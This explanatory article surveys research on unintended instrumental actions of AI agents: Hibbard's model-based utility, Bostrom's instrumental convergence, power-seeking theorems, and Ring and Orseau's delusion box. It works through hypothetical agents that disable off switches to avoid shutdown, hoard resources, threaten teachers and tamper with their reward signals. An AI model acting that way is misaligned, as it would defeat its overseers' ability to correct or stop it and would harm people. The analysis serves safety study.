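# Unintended instrumental actions of AI agents, and utility functions defined over a learned model as a remedy

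## Agents, utility functions and unintended instrumental actions

An unintended instrumental action is something an artificial agent does against its designers' wishes, and only because it raises the score they built the agent to maximise. The usual example is staying switched on. A program that computes digits of pi will compute fewer of them if someone turns it off, so a capable enough version has a reason to prevent that, even though survival isn't part of its task. It also has a reason to acquire money, electricity and processors, which help with nearly any task. An agent can also fail by neglecting the task and manipulating the score itself, for instance by tampering with the sensor or reward signal that the score comes from. Researchers call this self-delusion, or wireheading, a term taken from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. In 2012 Bill Hibbard,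 of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed to remedy self-delusion by computing the score from a model of the world that the agent learns, instead of from what it observes.

Most of the founding work dates from within a few years of that proposal. Omohundro (2007) argued without mathematics in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any sufficiently advanced system would protect itself and acquire resources. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, and later authors cite it by that year. In 2011 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, and separately Daniel Dewey, used the mathematics of rational agents to study such questions. Ring and Orseau introduced the "delusion box", a formal device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Hibbard (2012) replied to them in *Model-based Utility Functions*, and dealt with both failures in another paper that year,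 *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. Also in 2012, Bostrom restated Omohundro's argument in more philosophical terms in *The Superintelligent Will*. Hibbard's book on the subject was first issued in 2014, and its first full edition followed in 2015.

### The agent and its history

Hibbard took his framework from earlier work on rational agents. At each time step t, the agent sends an action a to the environment and then receives an observation o, each from a finite set. The history h is the record of all actions and observations so far. Adding an action gives ha, and adding the observation that follows gives hao. Hibbard (2015) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the history is all the information the agent has about outcomes, so the most general way to value outcomes is to value histories. A utility function u does this by giving each history a number between 0 and 1.

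The agent also needs some way to foresee what its actions will bring about. Its environment model supplies a probability, ρ(o | ha), that observation o will follow if the agent takes action a after history h. With these probabilities the agent can compare actions by the total utility it expects from each over the future, and not only at the next step. Later utility counts for less. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the utility of the next step, γ² that of the step after, and so on, much as a firm values a dollar of next year's profit below a dollar today. Two equations define the total value v:

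v(h) = u(h) + γ max v(ha), where the maximum runs over the possible actions a

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) v(hao), where the sum runs over the possible observations o

The value of a history is its present utility plus the discounted value of the best next action, and the value of an action is the probability-weighted average value of the histories it may lead to. Each equation uses the other, so the calculation branches into a tree of possible futures, which Hibbard compares to looking ahead in chess. The agent takes the action with the highest v(ha).

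Suppose a mail robot has a weak battery and two time steps left, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. At each step it can attempt a delivery or recharge its battery, and it then observes either "delivered", with utility 1, or "not delivered", with utility 0. A delivery attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 on the weak battery and 0.9 after a recharge. Recharging takes a whole step, so the robot always observes "not delivered" after it.

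The calculation runs backwards from the end. At the last step nothing comes afterwards, so the best action is to attempt a delivery, worth 0.3 on a weak battery and 0.9 on a full one. Now take the first step:

- If the robot attempts a delivery and succeeds, the resulting history is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.27. If it fails, the history is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The average is 0.3 × 1.27 + 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.57.
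- If the robot recharges, the resulting history is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The robot therefore recharges first, although recharging earns nothing. For any γ, delivering first is worth 0.3 + 0.3γ and recharging first is worth 0.9γ, so a less patient robot, with γ below 0.5, would deliver first.

The bounds on u and γ keep the totals finite. With utilities no higher than 1 and γ = 0.9, no future can be worth more than 10. Hibbard's journal paper allows other discount schedules, as long as the weights have a finite sum. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) shows why utility needs a bound: if an agent gives every computable hypothesis some probability and its utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of any policy is undefined. The proof needs some further assumptions, one of which de Blanc concedes may not be plausible. Without a discount, an agent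 may have no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the example of an agent that may press a button once, for a reward of 1 − 1/t if it presses at step t. Pressing eventually is better than never pressing, but waiting one more step always gives a slightly larger reward.

### Reward as a special case

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards that come from outside it. Each observation has an ordinary part, such as a camera image, and a reward r. The utility of a history is the last reward in it, and the rest of the framework is unchanged. An agent of this kind is a reward maximiser. Hibbard's example is a 2013 program from the company DeepMind that learned to play seven Atari games, with the game score as its reward. The program learned the values of actions directly and had no environment model, so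 a practical reward maximiser can work without the model that Hibbard's remedy requires.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that maximising the sum of a received reward captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. If he is right, researchers lose little by studying only reward maximisers. Wyeth and Hutter note that results in this area typically rest on assumptions that the history framework does not make, such as that the future depends only on the present state. They treat utility over histories as the general case and prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function, which roughly means one where events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. The ordinary sum of discounted rewards is a special case.

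Hibbard observes that in reinforcement learning the reward is part of the problem the agent has to solve, whereas a designer who wants a safe agent can treat the utility function as part of the solution. A reward also reaches the agent through its inputs, which it may be able to influence.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is the ideal reward maximiser. Its name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ, his symbol for the agent's prior beliefs. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations, discards those that conflict with its history, and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much (Hutter, 2012, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*). It then plans as the recursion prescribes. No computer can run AIXI, because the search covers all programs and no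 general procedure can tell which of them will ever finish. According to Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, although other agents do better in particular environments. Hibbard cites a different guarantee, Pareto optimality, which means that no agent can do better than AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another. However, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal over the same class of environments, so this guarantee does not distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

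AIXI also cannot model itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory begins to address this. Hibbard acknowledges a similar gap in his own equations, which assume that the agent will go on acting, that its utility function will stay the same, that it can always finish its calculations in time, and that nothing in the environment can damage it or spy on it. The equations therefore have no natural way to represent the agent's death. One way to represent death uses the fact that some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing predictions, which leaves a little probability unassigned. Several researchers interpret this missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two are the same.

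### Drives, goals or actions

Philosophers distinguish what an agent values for its own sake (final value) from what it values as a means (instrumental value). Bostrom applies this distinction to survival. People tend to value their own survival for its own sake. An artificial agent need not, but it may still have an instrumental reason to survive if its goal lies in the future and it could help achieve that goal. The mail robot's recharge has no final value, since it yields zero utility, but it has an instrumental value of 0.81. The robot's designers would be pleased to see it recharge, but the action would become unintended if the robot unplugged a hospital ventilator to free the socket. The calculated value of recharging would still be the same unless the utility function took the ventilator into account.

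The literature has three names for such behaviour. Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom found the word short and evocative but misleading, because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist. He remarks that people have no drive to fill out tax returns, though doing so serves most people's goals. He preferred "instrumental goals". Hibbard rejects both terms in favour of "unintended instrumental actions". His framework has a utility function, an environment model and a choice of actions, and nothing else that could count as a drive or a goal. The robot's program contains no separate goal of recharging that an engineer could delete. The robot recharges because doing so has the highest expected utility, and this changes only if the utilities, the probabilities, the discount or the available actions change.

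Hibbard anticipates the reply that instrumental goals might be real in some other framework, and answers with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences are never circular, and they meet two more technical conditions. Then some utility function represents those preferences, meaning the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Hibbard argues that, for preferences of this kind, any framework that does not maximise expected utility does worse. The theorem supports less than he wants, because it guarantees only that an observer could describe such preferences with a utility function. Whether a particular machine has such preferences, or contains anything that corresponds to that function, depends on how the machine works.

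For the agents his equations do describe, Hibbard's terminology affects how he approaches safety. In his book he considers harmful instrumental actions too numerous and subtle to list and defend against one by one. He asks instead whether each such action increases the given utility function, since a utility maximiser will spy, lie or seize computers only if doing so raises expected utility. If utility rises with human health and well-being, he writes, the agent will have no motive for an action that reduces them. This does not always follow, because a utility function that also rewards something else, such as output, may still favour an action that reduces health somewhat but increases output enough. The conclusion holds only if human welfare outweighs everything else in the function, so safety depends entirely on getting that function right.

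### Acting on the world and acting on the inputs

Hibbard's book covers survival and resources in one chapter and self-delusion in the next. They need separate treatment because they differ in whether the agent's utility still depends on the state of the world that the designers cared about. If the mail robot hoards every charging socket in the building and disables its own off switch to deliver more letters, it does deliver more, but it harms everyone else who needed a socket or wanted the robot off. If it instead rewires its sensor to report "delivered" at every step, its utility, which is computed from that observation, reaches its maximum while the letters stay in the bag.

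That test also classifies cases that look mixed. Hutter, listing open questions about a robot with AIXI for a brain, expected that it might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. This case belongs with the rewired sensor, even though the robot acts on a person in the outside world, because its reward no longer depends on how well it does its lessons. Hutter also asked whether the robot would hack its reward system directly, which he compared to taking drugs. He answered "likely no", because the robot would soon die and its long-term reward would be small, but he referred readers to Ring and Orseau, who had argued the opposite.

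In his abstract, Omohundro predicted that almost all systems would protect their "utility measurement systems from corruption", whereas Ring and Orseau argued that a reward maximiser would corrupt its own. Which behaviour to expect depends largely on what the utility function takes as its input. An agent that values delivered letters needs a reliable sensor and will guard it. If the agent values only the sensor's reading, a sensor stuck at "delivered" serves it better than a working one.

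Hibbard's 2012 proposal changes that input by computing utility from the agent's estimate of the world. This change would not stop the socket-hoarding robot, whose estimate of the world is already accurate. To prevent the hoarding, Hibbard relies on what the utility function assigns value to.

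## Why many different goals favour survival and resources

The mail robot hoards charging sockets because they help it deliver letters, and a lawn-mowing robot would have a similar reason to hoard them. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that nearly any goal gives an agent reason to protect itself and gather resources. If they are right, people can predict part of what a capable agent will do without knowing its goal. Later researchers proved versions of the claim in simple mathematical models, but critics have disputed how much those proofs show about real machines.

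### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's calculator of pi

Omohundro opened his paper with a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers take special precautions, he wrote, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He assumes that the robot picks whichever actions it expects to serve its goal best. It can't win games while it is off, and more computing power would help it win more of them. Its goal includes nothing about the interests of the people who own the other machines or who want it off, so it will do these things unless something else in its design counts against them. Little of this argument depends on the goal being chess, so it applies to many other goals too.

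Bostrom reached a similar conclusion by a more explicit route:

1. Intelligence, in the sense of skill at predicting and planning, can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. A highly intelligent machine therefore need not care about people.
2. Some things, including survival and resources, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
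3. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. Together with the second step, this is his instrumental convergence thesis.
4. So an intelligent agent that does not care about people is possible, and it would probably seek survival and resources all the same.

Bostrom's example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. With more matter, it could build more computers and calculate more decimals. People might threaten the machine, and their bodies and surroundings are matter it could use. Bostrom concludes that in many situations the machine would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats. It might cooperate with people for as long as that produced the most decimals. If it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once, so a long record of cooperation would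 be poor evidence of safety.

A machine with no rivals could still have reason to keep acquiring resources, even though it would have no use for status, which is partly why people accumulate wealth. Bostrom argues that it could always turn spare matter into more computers, backups or defences, and that matter becomes easier to obtain as technology improves. Launching one self-copying space probe could be enough to eventually settle a large part of the universe. Even a modest goal may not limit how much a machine acquires. One told to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Each check adds less than the one before, but a maximiser keeps checking as long as no other action has higher expected utility.

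Bostrom also limits the thesis in several ways. An agent without technology that makes gathering resources easy may find that it isn't worth the effort, and rivals of similar strength may already hold the available resources. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something goes on pursuing its goal. The thesis also predicts only the kinds of things an agent will pursue, and the agent may pursue them through a plan that no human would think of.

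### A choice among four outcomes

Neither author calculated how many goals favour survival, but the share can be worked out in a small example. Suppose an agent can either let its operators shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal might give each of the four outcomes a random value, drawn independently from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Each outcome then has a one in four chance of being the best. Three of the four require the agent to stay on, so staying on is best three times in four. With 99 outcomes available to a running agent, the figure would be 99 in 100.

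Counting gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four outcomes. Shutdown has the highest value in 6 of them, and one of the other outcomes does in the remaining 18.

Under the uniform distribution, shutdown is worth on average 1/2 and the best of three random values 3/4, so staying on gains the agent an average of a quarter of the scale. Staying on is favoured here only because the agent can choose among the three outcomes later. If chance picked one instead, the agent would have to compare shutdown with the average of the three, which is higher than the value of shutdown only half the time.

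Hibbard had seen the value of keeping choices open in a program he wrote in 1980 to play the board game Othello. The program scored each position as a weighted sum of features and learned the weights from experience. Its play improved greatly when he added a feature for the number of moves available to it minus the number available to its opponent. Afterwards, nobody in his university department could beat it, and its human opponents often had only one or two legal moves. Othello's rules give no points for having many moves, but having them and limiting the opponent's helped the program win.

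### Symmetry and power

The four-outcome count extends to larger environments. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. These have a finite set of states, and each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities. Each state has a reward, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of the rewards it collects. The researchers fixed the environment, varied the rewards, and asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

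To define "most", they start with any reward function and form every version of it that assigns the same numbers to the states in a different order. One action tends to be optimal over another if at least as many of these versions favour it as favour the other. In the four-outcome case, if an assignment makes shutdown best, swapping the values of shutdown and the first alternative makes the first alternative best, so the agent stays on. Each of the 6 assignments that favour shutdown has its own partner that favours staying on, so they can never be in the majority. The remaining 12 assignments, in which the second or third alternative is best, also favour staying on. The general proof uses the same swap, and applies wherever the part of the environment that one action opens up contains a copy of the part that another action opens up.

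Turner and colleagues also give a definition of power. A state gives an agent power to the extent that the agent can do well from there under many different reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest discounted total of rewards the agent can obtain starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and the average is over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction in front converts the total to a value per step. With uniform rewards, power is 1/2 for a shutdown state that the agent can never leave and 3/4 for a state from which it can settle permanently in any of three others, the same averages as in the four-outcome example.

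Two main results follow. The first is that, for any discount, actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal and to lead to more power, but this requires symmetries that few environments have. The second applies to many more environments, but only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend not to end up staying forever in any particular state, provided that they could instead stay forever in at least two others. Designers usually represent shutdown as a state that the agent stays in forever, so these agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, the game goes to a single final state when a ghost catches the player, while a surviving player can reach thousands of other lasting situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

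These theorems cover optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Learned behaviour in complex environments is rarely optimal, though Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over. The theorem about average reward concerns where an agent ends up, not the route it takes, and the paper includes an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone else.

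### Resources from regions the agent does not value

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an earlier model that deals with resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. The agent acts separately in each region, and many actions require resources, such as energy, materials or a technology. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final states of the regions. It is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same value to every possible state of that region. An agent indifferent to the region where people live would not necessarily leave it alone.

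The model gives little support to that hope. Suppose the agent can act in the region in ways that yield more resources than they use, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Suppose also that the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without outside resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then extracts resources from the region. This can hold even if the agent cares a little about the region. If the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth 5 units of utility to the agent, and the resources would bring more than 5 units elsewhere, the agent still takes them.

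They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent values 1s. It can burn a bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1. In one example, there are two regions of three bits each, and the agent starts with no energy and cares only about the second region, which starts as 000. If it leaves the first region alone, it has to burn one of the bits it cares about to flip another, and it finishes with a single 1. If it burns all three bits in the first region, it finishes with three. The agent also changes any region it does care about, turning bits into 1s wherever it can and burning nearly everything else. People who liked their region as it was would therefore lose whether or not the agent cared about it.

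In this model, the agent trades with people only while trade brings in more than taking would. Plentiful resources elsewhere don't protect a region, because a maximiser can use both. These results count against earlier arguments that powerful machines would ignore humanity because space has plenty of resources, or would trade with people because they gain from it. A region would be safe if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this is true of the Earth, where each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about ten times as much energy in living and dead organic matter. Their conclusion applies to an agent that finds the best strategy, and they acknowledge that the model cannot show when a more limited machine would begin to act this way.

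Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states of the environment, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares assign value to the final states of regions, so both results concern goals defined over states of the world. They apply to an agent that values delivered letters, even if its sensors have no faults. An agent that values only its own reward signal may also need to survive, but for a reason that starts from its control of that signal.

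### When more power is the default choice

Both models assume particular environments and particular kinds of goal. Tarsney (2025) tries to assume less in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* His agent maximises expected utility in a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Its goal is unknown, so he draws its utility function at random. He favours no outcome in advance and rules out no utility function, but assumes that the agent is not indifferent between all the outcomes. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about.

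The strength of the tendency towards power depends on what counts as a wider range. If one option gives the agent everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the option extends the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, a random agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even accept a small risk to get it. The tendency is weaker when the larger range merely resembles the smaller one with the outcomes relabelled. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger range, but not always more likely.

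Survival fits the first of these descriptions if a surviving agent could produce the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. In the four-outcome example, an agent that stays on could then still bring about the shutdown outcome later. Staying on would never be worse, whatever the agent's goal, and would be strictly better three times in four. Tarsney admits that this takes some idealisation. Real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others.

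He also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving each of the others with probability 1/3. Another lets it raise any one outcome to probability 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 gets an expected value of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which option gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goal, which the observer doesn't know.

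The pursuit of power predicts an agent's behaviour better when the agent has a good chance of gaining nearly all of it. Almost every expected-utility maximiser would want the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, unless the alternative is already very good or the attempt would sacrifice a great deal. Tarsney thinks the argument is much weaker in a world of many strong agents, where none can hope for such control and trying for it carries large risks. His results therefore give more reason to worry about one machine that is far ahead of everyone else than about many machines that keep one another in check. He acknowledges they do not show that real machines will have goals resembling random ones.

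### Useful to have and worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help most people with their plans, but few try to become one, since the attempt takes years and will probably fail. A superintelligent machine might find such things easier, but Gallow replies that what counts as a drawback depends on what the agent wants, so assuming the drawbacks are small already assumes something about its goals. A machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would act irrationally if it stopped to gather resources, because that would delay the milk.

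Suppose that in the four-outcome example, resisting shutdown reduces the value the agent gets by c, on the same scale from 0 to 1. If the outcomes' values are uniformly distributed, the chance that staying on is still best is 3/4 − c + c⁴/4. This chance falls from 75% to about 65% when c is 0.1, and to almost exactly 50% when c is 0.25. In the second case, staying on still gives every agent more outcomes to choose from, but about half of the agents would do better to let the shutdown happen.

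In his own model, Gallow draws the agent's desires at random and checks whether some choices have better than even odds. For a single choice between two acts, he finds that random desires are as likely to favour one as the other, whatever the acts would bring about. He concludes that nobody should give better than even odds to the machine promoting its own survival or acquiring resources. He does find biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping the agent's present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. The last is the effect in the four-outcome example, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival or power, although the two may coincide in a particular decision.

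In a reply to readers, Gallow explained that the random desires he gives the agent also cover worlds in which it dies early or never existed, just as a person can wish never to have been born. Shutdown therefore gets a random value like any other outcome, and in a one-off choice the agent prefers it half the time. This is a fair way to model complete ignorance about a goal, but it leaves out the main reason Omohundro and Bostrom gave for agents to favour survival, which is that a running agent can keep working towards its goal.

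Clark (2026) bases a reply on that reason in *The Veto Variable*. If a goal takes time to achieve and depends on the agent's continued work, shutdown before the work is done lowers the expected achievement of that goal, however many other goals would favour shutdown. Bostrom's pi-calculating agent is a clear example. Clark concedes to Gallow that this shows the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it does not predict what the agent will do. The reply still seems right for the machines people are likely to build, since developers rarely want an agent whose goal is best served by shutting it down, but it works less well for short errands like fetching milk.

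Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on the subject often conflate. The first is that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. The third is that they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Arguments for existential risk depend on the third claim. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He finds that the theorem of Turner and colleagues does not support the third claim. An agent that wants to be in a good position to achieve its goals may have the goal of helping people.

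He also criticises the way outcomes are counted. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour entering it. In the four-outcome example, splitting shutdown into five such states makes eight outcomes, and staying on is now best only three times in eight. If the theorem predicted behaviour, designers could make machines safe by offering them Dreamland. The natural response is that a sensible agent would value all those states about equally, so they should not count separately. But this response also casts doubt on the original count, which treated every outcome as a separate draw.

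Clark's remaining objection concerns the shuffled reward functions. A person who helps an old lady across the street could in theory have had the opposite values and robbed her, but that doesn't mean this was ever likely. Similarly, most rearrangements of an agent's values favour avoiding shutdown, but we can infer little from this about an agent whose values came from training. Turner and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Clark cites a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that partly answers the objection. They consider only goals that fit an agent's training, and argue that an agent with such a goal is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument assumes that training gives the agent such a goal.

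Thorstad's objections weaken the inference from ignorance about goals to catastrophe more than they weaken Omohundro's original argument. A machine built to produce as many decimals of pi as possible does worse when it is off, and we can see this without counting possible goals. Whether that machine would fight its operators depends on what it would lose by fighting and on what else it values.

### Whether the agent can represent its own death

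All of these models treat shutdown as something the agent can foresee. Turner and colleagues represent it as a state that the agent never leaves, and Tarsney represents it as a single remaining distribution over outcomes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent death only crudely, for example as a condition in which the agent's later actions have no effect. Hibbard's basic equations assume that the agent will go on acting and do not represent shutdown. Self-preservation therefore enters the calculation only if someone adds shutdown to the environment model or the agent learns to predict it.

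Suppose the mail robot's battery no longer runs down, each delivery attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, and the discount γ is again 0.9. If the robot delivers letters forever, its future is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9² × 0.9 and so on, or 9 in total. An operator will switch it off after the next step unless it uses that step to disable the switch.

- If the robot's model leaves out the switch, delivering now is worth 9. Disabling the switch wastes a step and is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The robot delivers its letter and makes no attempt to stop the operator.
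- If the model predicts "not delivered" at every step after the switch-off, delivering now is worth only 0.9, because nothing follows it. Disabling the switch is still worth 8.1, so the robot disables it.
- If the model includes the switch-off but the utility function gives a switched-off robot the full value of 1 at every step, delivering now is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9. The robot delivers its letter and lets the operator switch it off.

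The robot's actions are the same in the first and third cases, but only in the third has it taken the switch into account. A robot that ignores its off switch because its model is incomplete may start to defend itself once the model improves. The robot records no observations after a permanent shutdown, so it would have to learn what shutdown does from other evidence, such as what happens to other robots when someone switches them off.

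## Why a reward maximiser takes over its own reward signal

A mail robot whose utility is a reward signal may get more utility by setting that signal itself than by delivering letters. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument about AIXI, which he expected to find ways to control its reward channel. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models the problem formally and compares four kinds of agent.

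### The delusion box

The model divides the environment in two. The inner environment is the world the designers care about, with its letters, rooms and people. The delusion box sits between that world and the agent's inputs. Each action the agent takes has two parts: an ordinary action, which affects the inner environment, and a program d, which the box runs. If the inner environment produces the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

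o = d(oᵉ)

At first d passes every observation through unchanged. The agent can replace it with any other program, such as one that leaves the camera image alone and sets the reward to 1. The box represents any way a machine might alter its own inputs, including by reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward. For simplicity, Ring and Orseau assume that nothing in the inner environment can read d, so an operator couldn't catch the agent by inspecting the program.

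The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists. It has to infer this from experience, and at any time it gives the box some probability P. Let r̄ be the average reward per step that it can earn without using the box, where the maximum is 1. The two options then compare as follows:

- If the agent uses the box and the box exists, it gets a reward of 1 at each step. If the box doesn't exist, it gets at worst nothing. Using the box is therefore worth at least P per step.
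- If the agent does not use the box and the box exists, it gets r̄. If the box doesn't exist, it gets at most 1. Honest work is therefore worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), which equals 1 − P(1 − r̄).

The box is certainly the better choice once P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r̄). Collecting the terms in P gives P(2 − r̄) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that averages a reward of 0.5 per step from honest work uses the box once it is more than two thirds sure that the box exists. A mail robot that receives 0.9 per step would need to be about 91% sure. Increasing the reward for honest work raises this threshold, but the threshold reaches 100% only if honest work gives the maximum reward at every step.

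The formula gives an upper bound on the P at which the agent switches, because its assumptions favour honest work as much as possible. Suppose instead that honest work also earns r̄ in a world without a box, and that a failed attempt to use one earns nothing. The agent then switches once P exceeds r̄, which lowers the threshold in the first example from two thirds to a half. A failed attempt might even lose no reward, since the agent submits its ordinary action in the same step, and then any P above zero would be enough.

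*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves a related result for an agent that faces no such uncertainty. It assumes that one action yields the full reward of 1 from every state, while work on the task yields at most some amount r below 1. An agent that tampers at every step collects a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ). An agent that works for one step and then does as well as possible collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so each step of honest work lowers the agent's total reward, however patient it is. The assumption that tampering works from every state is strong, because it rules out anyone catching the agent and taking the action away.

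In both models, tampering is the best policy by the agent's own measure, so better planning makes it more likely. Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change raises its expected utility, would also use the box. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) notes that most research on the subject concerns exploits that are optimal for the agent and tests only whether agents find them. In the paper's own experiments, agents abandon their task even though doing so is not optimal, so a similar failure can occur when it is not the agent's best policy.

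### Four agents and one box

A reward signal is only one kind of utility that a machine can compute from its observations. Ring and Orseau considered three other agents, two of which also use the delusion box.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal to corrupt, but its designers still defined success by what it observes. It gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose the agent needs n steps to fake the right observations with the box and m steps to produce them honestly. Faking them is worth at least P × 2⁻ⁿ and honest work at most 2⁻ᵐ, so the agent uses the box if P exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ. For example, if the goal requires only a single "delivered" observation, which takes one step to fake, and an honest delivery takes five steps, the threshold is 1/16.

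The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It has to make many errors to learn how the real world works, because the world is complicated, but fewer to learn that a box exists, because that is only one fact. Once it thinks the box more likely than not exists, it has the box output something trivial, such as an endless string of zeros, which it predicts perfectly.

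The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can by some future date. Observations that it programs the box to produce don't help with this. If it programs the box to output zeros, for example, every hypothesis that includes a box remains possible no matter how many zeros it sees, because the box would output them in any world. To learn which of these worlds it is in, the agent has to observe the inner environment. It may use the box now and then, but not constantly.

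Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Hibbard replies that this agent's utility function and the way it weights the future are very specialised, and he wants a remedy that works for agents designed for many purposes. A knowledge-seeking mail robot would not falsify its own observations, but it would deliver a letter only if it expected to learn something from the delivery.

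The paper presents most of its results as "statements" backed by "arguments", which Hibbard points out look formal but are not complete proofs. For the reward maximiser, comparing the two options takes only simple algebra, but assuming that the agent has explored enough to give the box a high probability is a weaker step. The claim about knowledge-seeking concerns an ideal agent that already knows its true environment, and Ring and Orseau only expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

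The agents that use the box also differ in how much they can still see. The reward maximiser needs to fake only the reward, so it can still observe the world through the rest of its input. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace everything they observe, which leaves them blind. Ring and Orseau compare using the box to taking drugs, and think the comparison fits the blinded agents better because the reward maximiser can still reason and receive information.

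### From faking reward to staying intact

Hutter expected that hacking its reward would not benefit a robot, because the robot would soon die. The agents described so far cannot die, so they lose nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's code inside the inner environment, where other things can read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is there. The agent can now die, meaning that something may replace its program with one that does not pursue the agent's utility.

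They compare the reward maximiser with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 if it isn't. Their sixth statement is that the two behave identically under these conditions:

- The agent's code can only be the original program or a "simpleton", which repeats one fixed action, remains a simpleton and sets the box's output to 0.
- The agent can fake its reward and still see everything the inner environment produces, including the true reward, in the rest of its observation.
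- The agent knows how its environment works and acts optimally in it.

While its code is intact, the reward maximiser programs the box to give it a reward of 1. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0 from then on. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is intact, and so is the survival agent's utility. Both agents weight the future the same way, so they choose the same actions.

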